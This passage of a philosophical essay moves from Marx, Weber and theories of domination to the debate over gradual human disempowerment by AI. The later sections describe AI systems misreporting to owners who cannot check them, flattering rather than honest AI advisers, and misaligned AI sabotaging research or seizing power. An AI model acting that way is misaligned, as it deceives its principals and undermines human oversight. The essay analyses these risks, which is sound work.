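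That is a reasonable standard, but to meet it Postone needs something that labour time explains and ordinary costs do not. The upward ratchet in output doesn't qualify, because an economist who thinks value is a fiction can predict it from costs and prices alone. The claim that an hour always creates the same value is hard to test, since nobody observes value apart from prices and Postone has loosened the tie between them. His most distinctive prediction may be that an economy based on value will keep needing human labour however good its machines become. Aufheben complains that he offers no concrete analysis of either the Soviet Union or late twentieth-century capitalism, which might have shown that his measure explains more than its competitors do.

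Some Marxists also doubt that the argument is Marx's. Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Postone's "Resolution" of Marx's Imaginary Contradiction* cites a passage in which Marx calls the values of a coat and some linen "merely congealed quantities of homogenous labour". This suggests that by abstract labour Marx meant human labour of any kind, and didn't give it a special function of linking people together. If so, the first step of the argument is Postone's own. It may still be correct, but it has to be defended on grounds other than Marx's authority.

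### How the norm reaches particular people

Workers and mill owners learn of a new norm of socially necessary labour time through other people. A mill owner hears from a customer who has found cheaper cloth, a hand-loom weaver from a merchant who offers him less, and a mill hand from a foreman with a watch. Postone says little about this. When he introduces the norm, he leaves aside how the average comes about, beyond repeating Marx's remark that the process goes on behind the producers' backs. Aufheben objects that he turns the effects of market competition into "the reconstitution of social labour time", which makes it difficult to see who does what.

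Postone writes this way because he wants to identify what capitalism's mercantile, liberal, state-centred and global phases share. Merchants, ministries and shareholders may each have enforced the norm in different periods. But an account that covers all these cases explains a particular person's conduct only when someone adds what happens to that person if he works more slowly. Marx supplies this for the factory owner, whose rival will undersell him. Where nobody can supply it, "domination by time" only describes people keeping to the norm.

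How strongly the norm applies also depends on the kind of work. Calhoun, who was Postone's friend and colleague, points out that capitalism has not fully absorbed care within families, some cooperatives, or parts of science and scholarship. A woman who takes an hour rather than half an hour to feed her elderly father loses no customers. According to Calhoun, people may still think less of such work because they compare it with a full-time job, so the norm affects her indirectly. The norm would affect her directly if a care company employed her to feed other people's fathers and its rivals allowed twenty minutes a visit.

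## Weber on the iron cage, and where he parts from Marx

Competition explains why owners copy the first one to adopt a cheaper method, but not why that owner wanted a larger profit. Max Weber traced that wish to religion. He thought people had once built up capital because of their religious beliefs, but now had to continue whether or not they held them. He found a similar compulsion in armies, ministries and universities, even though they sold nothing.

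### How a calling became a compulsion

A calling, in the Protestant sense, is an ordinary occupation taken up as a task from God. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), Weber argues that the Puritans valued steady work in a calling as the surest proof of their faith. They also saw themselves as trustees of God's goods, accountable for every penny, so they were reluctant to spend their profits on pleasure. A Puritan manufacturer therefore earned a lot, consumed little, and invested the rest, even without pressure from competitors.

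The resulting wealth then weakened the belief. Weber quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion must produce industry and frugality, that these must produce riches, and that riches bring pride and love of the world. As a remedy, Wesley urged people who gained and saved all they could to also give away all they could. Weber argues that such movements generally had their full economic effect only after religious enthusiasm had peaked, when people still had the habits of work but had stopped looking for the Kingdom of God. By Benjamin Franklin's time, Weber says, the religious basis had died away.

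"The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so," Weber writes. He argues that machine production now determines the lives of everyone born into it, including people who take no direct part in business, and may do so until the coal runs out. A Puritan manufacturer's great-grandson may care nothing for God or duty, but when he inherits the mill he still has to pay for its machines and keep up with its competitors. Weber thought the pursuit of wealth in the United States had lost its religious meaning and often resembled a sport.

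The argument has two parts, one about what started this way of life and one about what keeps it going. The first is hard to establish. Weber concedes that nobody can measure how strongly Puritanism encouraged saving, and that he has traced the influence in only one direction, from religion to economic life. The second part could be true even if the Puritans had nothing to do with the rise of capitalism. It requires only that something penalises people who stop living this way. Weber says little in the closing pages about what that is, but he is much more specific in his later writings on markets and offices.

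### A cage or a shell

The phrase "iron cage" comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose English translation of Weber appeared in 1930. The Puritan preacher Richard Baxter had said that care for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak, which he can throw off at any moment. In Parsons's translation, Weber writes that fate decreed that the cloak should become an iron cage. Weber's German phrase is *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, translates as "shell as hard as steel".

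In 1975 Parsons couldn't remember having John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* in mind when he chose the phrase "iron cage", but in 1979 he was fairly sure he had looked it up. In Bunyan's allegory, a man who has turned away from God sits sighing in an iron cage and knows he will never get out. Baehr objects that the people at the end of Weber's book are not in despair. They are specialists and pleasure-seekers who believe they have reached a higher level of civilisation than anyone before them.

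Baehr adds that German has an expression for an iron cage, *eiserner Käfig*, which Weber didn't use. He also emphasizes that steel is a modern, manufactured metal that can be made flexible, though Weber may just have wanted something hard. The cloak is better evidence for "shell" or "casing", because a garment that hardens around its wearer becomes one, while "cage" changes the metaphor.

A prisoner in a cage still wants to leave and will do so if somebody opens the door, but a shell is part of the creature that carries it. A mill owner in Weber's shell might therefore keep his long hours even if all his rivals disappeared. Weber left open the possibility that new prophets or a rebirth of old ideals could end this condition.

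### Prices and account books

Weber's general term for the change is rationalization, meaning the spread of calculation, formal rules and specialised administration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his thesis about it a "grand meta-historical analysis" of the West's dominance in modern times. A thesis this broad is hard to test, but it includes several smaller mechanisms that can operate separately.

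One is market calculation. In a 1918 lecture on socialism, included in his *Political Writings*, Weber describes workers telling their employer that they can't live on their wages. The employer opens his books and shows them what his competitor pays. If he paid each of them even a little more, there would be no profit left for the shareholders and the bank would refuse him credit. Weber thought that an employer could show this in nine cases out of ten, in peacetime and in fiercely competitive trades. Weber had not counted cases, but the employer's reasoning is the same as the pottery owner's.

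Capital accounting means valuing everything a business owns in money at the start and end of a period and treating the difference as profit or loss. If a pottery is worth £10,000 in January and £9,900 in December, and the owner has neither put money in nor taken any out, he has lost £100, even if he never felt short of cash. An owner who paid for his clay and his daughter's wedding from the same purse could not have told whether his business or his household spending was ruining him. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, observes that modern firms separate business assets from private fortunes, and that the entrepreneur behaves as the "first official" of his own enterprise. Under competition, an owner's generosity hurts his business sooner or later, but with proper accounts he and his bank can see the cost within a year.

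Workers are subject to the same calculation. In the lecture, Weber describes a manufacturer who puts a new man at a machine on piece-wages and watches how much he earns. If the man earns less than a certain minimum, the manufacturer has to dismiss him, however low a wage he would accept, because he leaves an expensive machine partly idle. Slaveholders in antiquity did not select workers this way. They were tied to the slaves they had and lost capital when one died.

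In *Economy and Society*, Weber used the phrase "masterless slavery" for the position of workers and mortgage debtors under capitalism. A slave can beg his master for mercy, but a debtor whose mortgage belongs to hundreds of unknown bondholders has nobody to ask. Real markets are often less impersonal. For example, a mill owner who has bought cotton from one broker for twenty years may well get another month to pay. *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic* argues that Weber himself used a different model when he described actual trading.

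### Offices and files

Bureaucracy, in Weber's sense, is administration by trained, full-time officials. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, lists its features as a hierarchy of offices, written rules, a clear division of labour and appointment by qualification. Weber also says that officials keep files and do not own the money or equipment they use. He regarded bureaucracy as the exception in history. Even in large empires, rulers had usually acted through companions and court servants, giving them loosely defined powers for a particular task.

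Weber thought bureaucracy spread mainly because it worked better. A medieval knight supplied his own horse, armour and provisions, so he could take them home, whereas a modern army supplies everything and pays its officers a salary. In the lecture, he attributes this change partly to machines and artillery and partly to the efficiency of disciplined cooperation. Bureaucracy's technical superiority gives a ruler with rivals a strong reason to adopt it.

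Bureaucracy is permanent for a separate reason, which is that people come to depend on it for their living. Weber says that Russian soldiers in the First World War were for a long time unable to leave the trenches because each of them knew that his food depended on the quartermaster and other officials. In a passage that Baehr quotes, Weber calls the power of trained officials "absolutely unbreakable" once people depend on their work for even the most basic needs.

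"Unbreakable" is too strong, since the Russian soldiers eventually went home. Still, the mechanism explains why people who hate an administration may rebuild it within weeks of destroying it. Weber also notes that an office tends to continue under a new holder after its task is complete.

### Why rulers depend on their officials

Rulers also depend on officials. In a 1918 essay that later appeared in Polish as *Panowanie urzędników a przywództwo polityczne* (1996), Weber argues that real rule in a modern state lies with civil and military officials, because it is exercised through everyday administration much more than through parliamentary speeches or royal pronouncements.

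A minister who wants shorter hours in the state's coal mines has to ask the mining officials how much coal the country would lose. They may tell him that the trains would stop by January, and he can't check this unless he has other experts to ask. He can dismiss the head of the department, but the successor will have the same training and consult the same files. A king in this position may keep his title and go on signing the laws while his officials govern.

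According to *Max Weber: On Bureaucracy*, the people who coined the word "bureaucracy" wanted to suggest a servant trying to become the master. But a minister depends on his officials even if they have no such ambition. They may be willing to carry out any order loyally, but what they tell him still determines which orders he thinks are possible. He lacks the knowledge to form a sound decision and the means to carry it out alone. He doesn't face a rival about to undersell him, however, and he might stay in office for years after a serious mistake.

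Officials can also be on the losing side of this relation. In his lecture, Weber discusses a proposal for state representatives to sit with factory owners on the boards of industrial cartels. He expected the owners to dominate because they would know far more about their industry and have more at stake. Industry would then control the state. The power therefore comes from expert knowledge, whoever holds it. A minister has the most freedom where he can get a second opinion, for instance from a private mining company that competes with state-owned mines.

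### Whether accumulation is the cause or one case

Marx held that the mill hand works for the owner because he has no loom or land of his own. Weber accepts this but calls it "a serious mistake" to think it peculiar to private industry. The modern soldier doesn't own his weapons, and the official doesn't own his office. The assistant in a university chemistry department uses apparatus that belongs to the state, under rules he did not make, and can lose his place at any time. In Marx's account, owners reorganise work because they have to accumulate. Weber thinks the factory is one case of a general movement to concentrate equipment under a disciplined staff, and that accumulation is the form this movement takes in business.

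The army is Weber's best example, because princes took over the supply of their troops to win wars and keep control of the troops, and had nothing to sell. He also shows that the activities run for profit and those run by planned organisation have changed over time. Medieval Genoa left its colonial wars in Cyprus to share companies, which hired mercenaries and exploited the conquered land, while towns of the period organised their own corn supply rather than leave it to free trade. By Weber's day this had reversed, with the state running wars and merchants usually selling corn.

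But a cotton mill under competition cannot keep much the same routine for a generation, as a barracks can. Weber himself says that competition between entrepreneurs drives the selection of workers "to an extreme of intensity" and makes entrepreneurs replace skilled labour with machines. This suggests that Weber's general movement explains why a factory resembles a barracks, while Marx's accumulation explains why the factory changes faster.

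Some of Weber's evidence points to a third possibility, that rivalry drives both. A prince with an army of knights risked defeat by a prince with a salaried army, much as a hand-loom weaver risked ruin from the steam loom. If so, Marx's market competition is one of several kinds of competitive pressure. This explanation fits universities less well, since a chemistry department that falls behind seldom closes.

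### Löwith and Lukács

The German philosopher Karl Löwith compared the two thinkers in a 1932 essay, which New Politics' *Marx and Weber* quotes at length. In Löwith's reading, both describe means that have turned into ends. People set up firms and offices to serve their needs, and later have to adapt their lives to what these require. He found the reversal clearest in business, where people try hardest to be rational. A man who works every evening to enlarge a company, but has no use for the money, calculates each step correctly and still gains nothing he wants.

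Löwith says that Marx and Weber agreed on the problem but evaluated it differently. According to New Politics, Marx bet on a revolution, while Weber thought the system inevitable and resigned himself to it. Sayer's *Capitalism and Modernity* also emphasises how much they have in common. Weber noticed the similarity himself, remarking in the lecture that socialists speak of "the rule of things over men" and that a properly trained socialist blames the system for a worker's fate, not the individual employer.

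Marx and Weber described a similar condition, but that similarity does not show whose explanation is right. Georg Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist, tried to combine their explanations in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He used the term reification for the way relations between people come to look like things with laws of their own. He began with Marx's analysis of the commodity and treated Weber's rationalization as its consequence. In his account, employers who buy labour by the hour have reason to divide work into small measured tasks. They also need courts and offices whose decisions they can predict, so judges and clerks come to work by fixed rules, as mill hands do. Lukács concluded that workers could break this order if they recognised their own labour as a commodity within it.

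The combination explains fairly well why predictable law and factory production developed together. But it implies that all modern administration depends on the sale of labour, which is hard to reconcile with the princes' armies. It also implies that offices would lose their power over people in a society without wage labour, and Weber expected the opposite.

### What each expects if private ownership ends

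Weber's lecture summarises the prediction of the *Communist Manifesto*, which Marx wrote with Friedrich Engels. In Weber's summary, the workers first seize political power through their leaders. After a transitional dictatorship, an association of individuals replaces the old society, and no person rules over another. Marx's account of competition makes part of this plausible, because a pottery with no rivals can afford to limit the working day to ten hours.

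Weber asked who would be in charge, a question he thought the *Manifesto* left unanswered or answered ambiguously. He expected it to be officials, because a modern economy needs specialists with years of training. He said that miners in the state pits of the Saar lived exactly as miners in private pits did, but were worse off in one respect because they could not strike against the state. He argued that political power can limit economic power as long as government and business have separate bureaucracies. If the state ran business too, the two would become a single body with the same interests that nobody could supervise. He concluded that "the dictatorship of the official" was advancing.

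Weber also considered an economy run by consumers, but thought it unlikely because people who share only a wish to buy things rarely organise. He pointed out that even during wartime hunger, most German housewives were reluctant to give up their own cooking for canteen meals that were good and much cheaper.

The Saar pits are weak evidence against Marx. Weber brings them up when discussing a plan for the state to share in cartels' profits, and he says that profit would still direct such an economy. The example shows that a new owner changes little while profit remains the aim, and many Marxists would agree. Weber's argument about trained specialists is a stronger objection because it would apply even if profit disappeared.

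The two predictions are therefore compatible. A state economy without rival firms might put less pressure on each worker to work fast, as Marx's mechanism implies, while giving officials more control over where he works and what he eats. The Soviet Union later provided a partial test of both.

### Organisations that become alike without competing

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Walter Powell noticed students in bright clothes running into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in sober business dress. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) tells this story about the origins of a 1983 article by Powell and Paul DiMaggio. *Institutional Isomorphism* (Talking About Organizations) explains that they thought the bureaucratization Weber feared had already happened, and that they offered a different explanation of why organisations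 keep becoming more alike.

DiMaggio and Powell argue in *The iron cage revisited* that the state and the professions have replaced the competitive market as the force driving bureaucratization. They describe three kinds of pressure on organisations. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, as when a hospital adopts the budget categories of the ministry that funds it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to imitate others. A new college, for example, may copy a famous one because nobody knows which teaching methods work best. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same procedures in training and take them from one employer to the next. An organisation can change under any of these pressures without becoming more efficient.

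On this account, bureaucracy's spread would no longer be evidence of the technical superiority Weber attributed to it, and an organisation could be stuck with a useless procedure because its funders expect it. But similarity alone doesn't confirm the theory, because competition can also make organisations alike, as when potteries all buy the cheapest kiln. The article's hypotheses offer a better test because they concern conditions that vary between fields, such as dependence on centralised resources, unclear goals and uncertain technology. If hospitals with a single funder resemble one another more than hospitals with many, and their costs are no lower, competition is a poor explanation for the similarity.

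### Being undersold and being unable to check

Several of these pressures could lead people to use AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* combines them in its argument. If a tile company replaces its designers with an AI system because a rival has cut prices that way, it is under the kind of pressure Marx described. It could keep its designers if it had a patent, or if there were an enforceable agreement among all the tile companies. If it buys the system only because every other company has one and consultants recommend it, DiMaggio and Powell describe its situation better.

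A welfare ministry can become dependent on an AI system even though it has no competitors. Suppose it lets an AI system assess claims because the system is faster than the staff, and over the next ten years the people who know how to assess claims retire. A minister who dislikes the results is then in the position of Weber's ruler. He can order a change, but he relies on the system to estimate what the change would cost, and he can't easily interrupt the system because claimants need their payments on time. An agreement among competitors would not help him. He would have to keep paying people to assess some claims by hand, so that someone could recognize when the system was wrong.

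## Whether domination needs someone who dominates

The minister who cannot check his officials' figures and the mill owner who must match his rivals' prices both face limits that nobody set on purpose. Political philosophers disagree about whether to call this domination. Some hold that only an agent can dominate, so capitalists dominate their workers, while the market at most constrains the capitalists. Others hold that a market can dominate everyone who depends on it, including the rich.

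Suppose a woman owns a translation agency that takes in £2 million a year and spends nearly all of it, mostly on forty translators. She also has £10 million invested elsewhere. Her rivals begin using AI systems and halve their prices. If she matches them and keeps her staff, the agency will lose about £1 million a year. The agency can't survive as a business unless it automates, but she will be rich even if it closes.

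### Pettit's definition

In this debate, republicans are philosophers who take from ancient Rome the idea that a free person has no master. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) holds that an agent dominates a person in a choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. An employer who can fire people for speaking about politics dominates them in that choice, even if he lets them say what they like at election time.

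The agent can be a person or an organised group, but it has to know it has the power. Pettit thinks domination becomes a serious complaint when the power extends to a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter most for life in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. The law has to define them so that everyone can enjoy them at once.

None of the agency owner's rivals seems to have this kind of power over her. Each cuts its prices to keep its own customers. Her rivals and customers could ruin her together, but Pettit distinguishes a power that some agent already has from the mere possibility of such an agent forming. In his example, the hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting her. The translation agencies have no such understanding. Keeping one's customers is also a poor candidate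 for a basic liberty, because the owner could not have it while her rivals were free to sell more cheaply.

On Pettit's definition, then, competition constrains the owner but nobody dominates her. That could change if a single AI company supplied every agency and could cut her off at will.

### Owners as the dominators

*Spurious radicalism* (2026) notes disapprovingly that some republicans have tried for more than a decade to bring Marx's criticism of capitalism into their theory. One of them, Alex Gourevitch, argues that owners dominate workers by upholding a system of property that leaves other people with only wages to live on. He thinks every owner intends to uphold this system, because anyone who uses productive assets relies on the defence of private ownership. On this view, the agency's owner and other owners together dominate her translators, regardless of the price war.

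Nicholas Vrousalis, another socialist republican, thinks that exploitation always involves domination but that domination can occur without exploitation, according to Cicerchia, Glyn-Williams and colleagues in *Exploitation and the Theory of Domination w/ Prof. Nicholas Vrousalis*. A kind employer may take no unfair advantage of his workers, but like a kind slave master he still has power over them. In a May 2026 lecture, *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, the political theorist Chiara Cordelli quotes Vrousalis's example of seed corn. If a few people hold all of it, everyone else has to work for them, so owning the corn gives them control over people.

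Gourevitch's claim about intention is the weaker part of his argument. Cordelli objects that intending to do something does not mean intending everything it presupposes. She also points out that workers' savings can depend on how well an asset manager does. Some of the forty translators may own shares, through their pensions, in the company whose system replaces them, and it would be odd to say that they intend to uphold their own domination.

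Vrousalis's argument doesn't depend on what owners intend. The agency's owner can decide which five translators to keep and what to pay them, whether or not she enjoys deciding. But she can't keep all forty without either putting in her own money or letting the agency fail. Vrousalis can accept this and call it a constraint.

### The market as the dominator

William Clare Roberts argues in *Marx's Inferno* that owners suffer domination too. A market price results from many people's decisions, and none of those people has to justify a decision to anyone it affects. The agency's customers can leave without consulting its owner, and she has nobody to appeal to. She also can't foresee the effects of her own choices once they combine with everyone else's. In Cordelli's summary of this view, the market makes even the capitalist incapable of free, responsible action.

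Scholars have had a similar disagreement about the German philosopher Theodor Adorno. Axel Honneth read him as describing a society run from above by administrators who consciously manage both the economy and culture. In *Adorno, Marx, and abstract domination*, Lichtenstein replies with a passage in which Adorno and Max Horkheimer say that even the culture industry's planning is imposed on it by the surrounding society. Borrowing Postone's concept of abstract domination, Lichtenstein concludes that Adorno was describing a loss of autonomy at the top of society as well as at the bottom. The passage supports this reading of Adorno, but it isn't evidence about what any particular film executive could have done differently.

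### Cordelli against both sides

Cordelli argues that ownership alone does not give anyone power over workers. Machines and savings become capital only when investors expect them to yield a profit and value them accordingly, a process she calls capitalization. In the early 1980s the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation, investors withdrew from manufacturing, and many factories in the old industrial states closed. The machines still worked, but their owners no longer had workers to give orders to. Whereas a slave master has power as soon as the law recognises him as the owner, a factory owner's power depends on investors' expectations, which no owner controls, so Cordelli concludes that owners do not always dominate.

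In a reply, a defender of the socialist republicans accepts that an owner's power depends on how investors value his assets, but denies that the owner has to control that valuation. Someone who owns every well in a town can make people work for water without controlling how much they value it. A gangster may have power only because everyone believes he will enforce his demands, and he may not control that belief.

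The reply is convincing on this point, since the slave master's power also depended on courts he did not run. But Cordelli is still right that the owner of a closed factory dominates no one by owning it. The reply does support the claim that owners as a class have power over workers as a class, because most workers still need to find an employer even if some owners lose their power.

In the May 2026 lecture, Cordelli repeated her argument without mentioning the reply. She did address another defence of the socialist republicans, drawn from Immanuel Kant. Her critic relies on a version of it, arguing that free and equal people could not justify capitalist property to one another because it makes some of them servants of others. Cordelli answers that an employer who sets the terms of someone's work controls only that person's productive activity, so citizens could jointly authorise the arrangement.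 This answer seems too quick, because a translator who works fifty hours a week and fears dismissal may also have to arrange her home, her children's schooling and what she says in public to suit her employer.

Cordelli is just as critical of Roberts. She calls impersonal domination incoherent because a market has no will and, since everyone is subject to it, gives nobody a lower status. If an uncontrolled power were enough for domination, a hurricane would dominate the towns in its path. Her critic agrees about this.

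But a market, unlike a hurricane, has rules that people can change. Cordelli replies that if a state could change the rules but doesn't, the state may dominate, but the market still does not. Her claim about status is harder to defend. Everyone may be subject to the market, but when prices fall, a translator has to look for another job, while the agency's owner only has to review her investments. Still, this inequality might only show that some people need an employer and others do not, which brings the argument back to Vrousalis.

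Cordelli replaces domination with alienation. She writes, "The mode of investment rules, not the investors." Investors have no procedure for deciding together, and their interests differ. Those who own wind farms may gain from a climate law that oil investors oppose. Yet their separate choices determine which industries grow and which disappear. Citizens therefore cannot see their society as the result of their own decisions, or endorse it as an expression of what they value. The agency's owner is alienated in this way as much as her translators are.

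### Domination by a class that never acts together

Cordelli's critic offers another way to hold that domination has dominators without requiring them to form a single agent. Two sunbathers see a child drowning, and they can save her only if one swims north and the other swims south. Neither has a duty to go alone, because the attempt would fail and break the swimmer's hand. Each reasonably but wrongly believes that the other is a racist who won't help a non-white child, so they never agree on a plan and she drowns. The critic holds that the two were jointly required to save her, although neither was required to act separately. Capitalists could likewise wrong workers together, though no capitalist does so individually and they have never formed a group with a will of its own.

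This view departs from Pettit, who would not count the sunbathers or the translation agencies as a dominating group until they knew they could rely on each other. It also depends on the capitalists being able to act together. The Staffordshire potters said they could not do so by agreement among themselves. If they were right, it is unclear what they were jointly required to do beyond asking for a law.

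### What "ruled" can mean

People who say that competition rules an owner may mean that she has few options, that she is subject to a power she does not control, or that competition harms her. The translation agency example shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

The agency has two options if it is to cover its costs, but its owner has many more. She could retire, start another business, or cover the losses from her own £10 million for about ten years, even if it earned nothing. A translator whose only marketable skill now sells for half as much may have hardly any options. Having few options also doesn't mean being ruled, since a castaway has few and nobody rules him.

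However much money the owner has, she can no more control the price of translation than her translators can. Her money protects her from most of the consequences, while the translators are subject to her decisions as well as to the price. Pettit and Roberts disagree about whether being subject to the price is domination, because Pettit thinks power has to belong to an agent to count as domination.

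As for harm, the owner loses at most an agency she may have been proud of, while the translators lose their income.

It is therefore plausible that competition rules everyone, including owners, if this means that nobody controls it. The claim is mostly false of this owner if it means that she has few options or suffers much. Even if owners cannot set prices, they are not necessarily in the same position as the people they dismiss.

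### If no human decides

Suppose that AI systems set prices, grant credit and decide whom to hire, and that no human can overrule them. Pettit counts anything as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He applies this test to a local council and to a team of lifeguards who follow ready-made plans. An AI system that controlled all lending in a country could plausibly pass the test. If it could also refuse anyone a loan at will and represented that power to itself, it would come close to dominating people in Pettit's sense, however generously it lent. Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power, and it is debatable whether such a representation counts as awareness.

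His definition gives a different result if thousands of AI systems trade with one another and none can interfere with a particular person at will. People might then be poorer and have less influence than under a dictator, yet by his definition nobody would be dominating them. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to prefer Roberts's account. But Roberts describes a power that people exercise over one another through their combined decisions. His account would still apply if the systems bought and sold on people's behalf. If no human preferences entered the market, its power over people would be closer to that of a hurricane, even though people had built the market.

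The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper complaint is subordination, meaning that one person ranks below another. He holds that only natural persons can be subordinate to one another, and that ranking an individual below a collective body would be a category mistake. If the same is true of machines, being under their control would not make people inferior to anyone. Pettit's concern with power fits the loss of human control better, since people could still be at the mercy of a system that has no rank.

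Gourevitch and Vrousalis could easily identify who dominates as long as some people owned the AI systems and could direct them, because everyone else would depend on those owners. If the owners held only a legal title and could not change what the systems did, they would receive the income but no longer decide how anyone worked or lived, so it would be hard to call them rulers.

Cordelli considers a trustworthy and transparent machine that makes a person's major life decisions, such as whether to have children, for good reasons. Cordelli thinks something is still wrong, because the person cannot regard the resulting life as her own doing. She makes the same claim about a whole society, so on her view an automated economy could be objectionable even if it harmed nobody and had no dominator. Her critic argues that domination can explain this too, because a people cannot validly agree to hand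 its decisions to a machine, just as a person cannot validly agree to become a slave. That is a good reason to treat such an agreement as void, but it leaves open who the master would be if the machine had no goals of its own.

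## The claim that AI competition could disempower owners and officials too

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without anyone planning or directing it, and without any AI system seeking power. They think the gradual replacement of people by AI could leave owners and heads of state with as little influence as everyone else. The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that owners and heads of state would.

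### Why institutions have served people so far

People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also steer institutions by being needed. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its taxpayers. It also can't abuse them beyond a certain point, since its soldiers come from the same families and may refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that institutions' dependence on people matters more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

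Governments funded mainly by oil already depend less on their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy, and have less need to consult anyone else. Something similar might happen where taxes come mostly from AI companies' profits. But oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, so we can learn little from them about how a government would act if it didn't depend on its citizens at all.

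AI could replace the soldiers and clerks as well. It could also change which ideas survive. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief no matter how much harm it did.

The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough for people to notice and correct a decline. The owners of the Staffordshire potteries needed children's labour every day and still wore the children out, which shows how little protection people can get from being needed.

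### How delegation could spread upwards

A manager who insists on approving every purchase will be slower than a rival who lets an AI system buy on its own. Firms that expect AI to take over a job also stop training people for it, so after some years few people could take it back. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that an army that rejects a superior AI system "may appear irresponsible". As such systems take on more tasks, operations become too complex for officers to oversee.

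People working with AI assistants may displace others before AI systems do so alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that these people could outcompete unaided workers even if their work reflected human values less well. A person would still approve every piece of work. This is a conjecture about the economy that a study of chatbot use can't confirm.

Governments could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state when the state no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep one another in check, given that they start in reasonable condition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence among them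 can work in either direction. This shows that checks and balances may fail, but not how likely that is.

### What disempowerment would mean for an owner

Suppose a family owns a shipping line, and AI systems now choose its routes, buy its ships and do the work of its crews and clerks.

Power might concentrate in this family and a few others like it. The sailors have lost their wages and their power to strike, but the family can still keep a ferry running to a poor island if it wants to.

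Or the family might still own the company but no longer control it. The dividends still arrive, but nobody in the family understands the business well enough to direct it. When they ask for the island ferry, the AI system running the company reports that the banks would withdraw their loans, and the family can't check whether this is true. Other people, such as the banks' directors or a minister, may still be able to decide what happens.

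In total disempowerment, no human being can change what the systems do together. The directors, the minister and the voters are all in the same position as the family. The forum essay *human empowerment in an ai society* makes a similar distinction, and compares the case where everyone loses at once to an arms race that none of the countries involved wanted.

Losing influence is also different from becoming poor, since owners could lose all of their influence and remain comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to get food or land because AI-run industries outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. By that standard, the family isn't permanently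 disempowered if it could hire independent experts and take charge again within five years.

### Davidson's case for concentrated power

In this debate, an AI system is aligned if it does roughly what its developers or users want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Davidson accepts that misaligned AI could disempower everyone, but if AI is aligned, he expects power to end up with a small number of people.

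Davidson first argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, each has to pay for the computers it runs on. Since anyone can run more copies, competition should push their pay down to about that cost and leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings at more than half. Another participant in the discussion of his post replies that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs and build a lasting lead. Davidson concedes that AI wages might not fall all the way to the cost of computing.

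He also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners. The shipping family can match its rivals by letting AI systems earn as much as possible on its behalf, without supervision. This is a strong point, because competition can push owners to delegate decisions without pushing them to give away the proceeds.

AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. Those who fell for harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished.

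Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. But he can't see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the AI companies, who have more slack than anyone else, would lose power too. There are only dozens of them, they could ask truthful AI advisers where their rivalry was heading, and they would deal with one another often enough to have a reason to keep their bargains. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of the winnings.

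Davidson doesn't think delegation is bad in itself, since capable, aligned AI might make better decisions than people do, much as adults make better decisions than a ten-year-old. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AIs doing research at great speed would probably either be reliable enough to help fix the problem or so unreliable that they sabotaged the work, and sabotage is part of the more familiar danger of AI seizing power.

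Davidson concludes that total disempowerment is possible even if alignment is solved. He guesses it is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, from notes he calls very rough and wrote after a couple of days on the paper. Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Qureshi summarises an interview whose guest thinks growing inequality and a declining ability to understand events could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

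Davidson then argues the other side. If customers prefer AI that flatters them, and honest AI embarrasses the companies that make it, those companies might stop offering honest AI and eventually lack it themselves. Leaders would then have no adviser to warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected, though he still thinks employees would want truthful AI for their own use. The argument weakens his objection, because the few people at the top can coordinate only if they know what they are about to lose. One commenter points out that political leaders already regularly choose bad advisers.

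### The king's revenue service

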